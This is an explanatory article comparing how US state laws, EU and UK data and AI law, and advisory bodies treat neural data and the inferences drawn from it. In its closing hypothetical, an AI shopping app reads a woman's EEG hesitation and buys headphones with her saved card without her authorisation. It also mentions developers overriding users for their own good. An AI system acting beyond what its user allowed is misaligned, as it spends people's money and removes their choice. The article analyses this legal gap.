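Colorado's HB 24-1058 added neural data to the "sensitive data" protected by the state's privacy act. It classes neural data as a kind of "biological data", which the law defines as data used or intended to be used for identification. A bank that uses EEG to identify customers therefore needs their consent, but a shop that uses the same EEG to estimate which headphones a customer likes can argue that it doesn't need hers, because it already knows who she is from her account. The recording is still personal data, but the stricter consent rule may not apply when it is used to infer what people want.

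California's SB 1223 has no such requirement. A company may collect neural data without opt-in consent, and it is then up to the customer to tell the company to limit its use of the data to certain purposes, such as providing the service she asked for.

California's law covers inferences better. It already treated an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or behaviour, and the state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that people can ask to see such inferences. According to a Nature article excerpted by Law in Action, companies could still sell inferences about someone's mental health or politics. A customer in California can tell a company not to sell these inferences, but she has to know they exist. It is less clear whether an inference drawn from EEG also gets the extra protection for sensitive information.

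The definitions also treat similar signals differently. If one company uses a shopper's EEG to detect that she is hesitating and another uses her pupils, Montana's law covers the EEG data but not the pupil data, although both companies learn the same thing about her.

There is no equivalent federal law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data, but only case by case, and that it cannot regulate medical devices directly. Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would require the FTC to study neural data and related signals, such as eye movements, and recommend rules, but it would not itself give headset users new rights. It does not appear to have become law by November 2026.

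### Europe's rules on data and AI

According to the European Brain Council's *A European strategy for neurotechnology*, a think tank mapped 22 EU regulatory frameworks that bear on neurotechnology and found that they were not designed with it in mind. The most important is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes an EEG recording linked to a user's account and any preference inferred from it, such as a preference for cake.

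A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, but this doesn't have to be consent. It can also be a contract with the customer or, in some cases, the company's legitimate interests. The rules are stricter for "special categories" of data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Neural data is not on the list, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data also falls into a special category if it reveals such information indirectly. An EEG analysis that suggests depression would therefore qualify, while one that suggests a taste for chocolate probably would not.

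The GDPR also restricts decisions that are made entirely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This would cover software that refused someone a loan because of her EEG, but probably not software that ordered her lunch.

The EU's AI Act deals with inferences more directly, defining an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require biometric data to identify anyone, so EEG probably counts as biometric data. The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it allows emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk and requires whoever uses the system to inform the people exposed to it. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according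 to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

The AI Act separately bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and its preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means of using them. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A menu app that probes a diner's reactions and raises the price of her favourite dessert by a dollar would probably not be banned, because the harm is too small.

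Lewis Silkin explains that neural data is not automatically special category data under the UK's own version of the GDPR either, but a 2025 act lets the government add it to the list. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has used a broad working definition of neurodata. Bristows' *Can you read minds yet* quotes it as including "second order inferences" based directly on the recordings. The definition guides the regulator's work but does not change the law.

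### What advisory bodies recommend

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not binding, but it covers more than most of the statutes. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) explains that UNESCO calls information from eye tracking, heart-rate monitors and facial expression analysis "indirect neural data". UNESCO also warned against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and called for explicit consent and full transparency.

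The UK regulator, the ICO, doubts that consent is a workable basis for using neural information, because people produce it subconsciously and cannot be sure what it may reveal. It commissioned a citizens' jury to find out what the public would accept, and Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* reports the results. The 20 jurors met online three times in March 2026 to hear from specialists and discuss possible uses. Most were comfortable with devices whose users control their own data, such as sleep aids. They opposed using neural data to monitor concentration at work or school, where people might find it hard to refuse. They also wanted limits on its use in targeted advertising and in automated decisions about access to services such as insurance.

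The jurors asked for simple opt-in consent but did not want to rely on it alone. Many supported a separate legal category for brain data, and they wanted companies to build in protections such as storing data on the device. Twenty people cannot represent the whole country, but their views are useful because they had time to learn about the subject. The ICO will draw on those views for guidance it plans to put out for consultation in early 2027.

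LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, reports that an October 2026 paper by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) examined company practices, drawing on 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms generally treated "inferred data", such as a model's estimate of someone's emotions, as a separate category. If companies already separate inferences from recordings, a law could require them to do the same when they ask for consent. The OECD recommends clearer rules on how to classify neural data and who is responsible for it, but doubts that a single set of rules would suit every use.

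The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, thinks data rules are too narrow a starting point. In its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group raises concerns about systems that might infer hidden mental states, adapt to the user and influence her through continuous feedback, though it accepts that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed. These concerns apply to the image generator that learned from each reaction what to show next. A user might consent to every recording without foreseeing how the feedback loop would change what she wants.

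### Regulating by use

Muñoz argues in The Transmitter that the law should regulate neural data according to how people use it, not where it comes from. He worries that differing definitions across American states make it difficult for basic researchers to collect and share recordings. A law based on use could leave a university's memory study largely alone but impose strict conditions on a shop that analyses the same kind of EEG to set prices.

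A related proposal from the World Economic Forum (2026) would cover systems that can make sensitive inferences about mental states in ways that may affect autonomy. In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) call for protection from inferences, whatever technology produces them. Oxley runs the implant company Synchron, which would benefit if the law did not single out brain recordings. But the argument is sound, because a shopper needs as much protection when her hesitation is inferred from her pupils as when it is inferred from her EEG.

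The main objection is that protection may come too late. A company can store a recording today and find a new use for it in ten years, when decoders are better, and a thief will not follow rules about use. Jared Genser, a lawyer who advises the Neurorights Foundation, recommends treating neural data and the inferences drawn from it as sensitive from the start. The citizens' jury similarly asked for a special legal category.

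A law that regulates how companies use neural data is also hard to enforce if nobody outside the companies can see what they do with it. The journal Science examined the privacy policies of 57 companies that sell devices for recording the brain's electrical signals. Four had no policy and another 11 had policies that covered only visitors to their websites, so about a quarter of the companies had no privacy policy telling buyers what happened to their recordings. To enforce such a law, regulators would need the power to inspect companies' records and models.

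A law could combine the two approaches by setting basic conditions for collecting brain recordings, such as security and a time limit, and stricter conditions for particular uses, including uses of inferences from other signals. Researchers would still have to meet the basic conditions, but not every memory study would have to meet the stricter conditions for advertising.

### Making developers loyal to users

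In a July 2025 preprint, Farahany and colleagues proposed that developers owe users a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must act loyally in another person's interests and avoid conflicts with their own. The duty would protect a user even if she clicked "accept" without reading the terms. For example, a developer could not use her hesitation to sell her something she would regret, even if the terms allowed it.

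The idea builds on the work of Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, who argued that online companies should be "information fiduciaries" for their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies also owe duties to shareholders. A company that earns its money from targeted advertising can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. The conflict is smaller for a company that earns its money from subscriptions, unless it also takes a commission on what its users buy.

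A duty of loyalty also doesn't settle who should decide. A well-meaning developer might conclude that an indecisive user would be happier if its software chose for her. A lawyer who is sure a settlement would be good for a client still needs the client's agreement to accept it. A fiduciary duty for BCI developers would need the same limit, or developers could use it to justify overriding users for their own good.

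### A headset that buys headphones

Suppose a woman is comparing two pairs of headphones in a shopping app while wearing an EEG headset. The software infers that she is hesitating, predicts that she prefers the $60 pair and buys it with her saved card. She had accepted the app's general terms but never agreed to let it buy things for her.

| Rules | Recording | Inference that she is hesitating | Order |
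|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Opt-in consent only if the EEG is used or meant for identification | Ordinary personal data | Privacy act does not require her approval |
| California | Sensitive, so she can limit some uses | Personal data if it is part of a profile of her | Privacy act does not require her approval |
| Connecticut and Montana | Consent required | Unclear whether it counts as neural data | Neural data rules do not require her approval |
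| GDPR | Legal basis required | Legal basis required, and she can ask to see it | Extra safeguards only if the effect on her is significant |
| EU AI Act | Covers the AI system, not the recording alone | Notice required if it counts as emotion recognition | Banned only if it meets the conditions for manipulation |
| Consumer law | Usually no specific rule | Usually no specific rule | Her agreement required |

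The recording is the easiest part to regulate, although Colorado's identification requirement may leave a gap. Inferred hesitation is harder to regulate. It is not clearly an emotion or an intention, so the company could argue that the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not apply. It is also unlikely to count as health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation also fits the order poorly, because it concerns techniques that push someone into a decision, and the woman made none. The software bought the headphones while she was still thinking. If it had used her hesitation to time a false "last pair left" warning, the ban would be more relevant, but a $60 purchase might not amount to the significant harm the ban requires.

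Older consumer laws give her the best protection. In the EU, an online shop must get customers to explicitly acknowledge that their order requires payment. If they order by pressing a button, its label must make this clear. Customers are not bound by an order if the shop breaks these rules. In 2019, a Munich court ruled against Amazon's Dash buttons, which reordered household goods when pressed, partly because the label did not make the duty to pay clear. Dash customers had at least pressed a button, whereas a brain-computer interface could place an order by inferring what she wants. In the United States, the FTC has treated charges without the account holder's consent as unfair. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases that children had made in apps without their parents' permission.

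These laws don't depend on how the company worked out what she wanted. They would protect her equally if it had used her browsing history or a decoder that was right 99 per cent of the time.

The company could try asking her to set a default in advance, such as buying the cheaper pair, up to $60, if she has not chosen within ten minutes. Like the standing order for soup, that would be a real instruction, provided she gave it separately from the general terms. An instruction to "buy whatever I seem to want" would be much weaker, because she could not tell in advance what she was authorising or check afterwards whether the app had followed it.

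Even if her instruction is clear, the decoder may wrongly detect hesitation after she has decided to buy neither pair. EU law usually lets her return an online purchase within 14 days, but the right has exceptions, such as food that spoils quickly, and it does not help if she fails to notice the order. The agreement should therefore require the app to notify her before it pays, give her time to cancel and make the company bear the cost of a misread signal.
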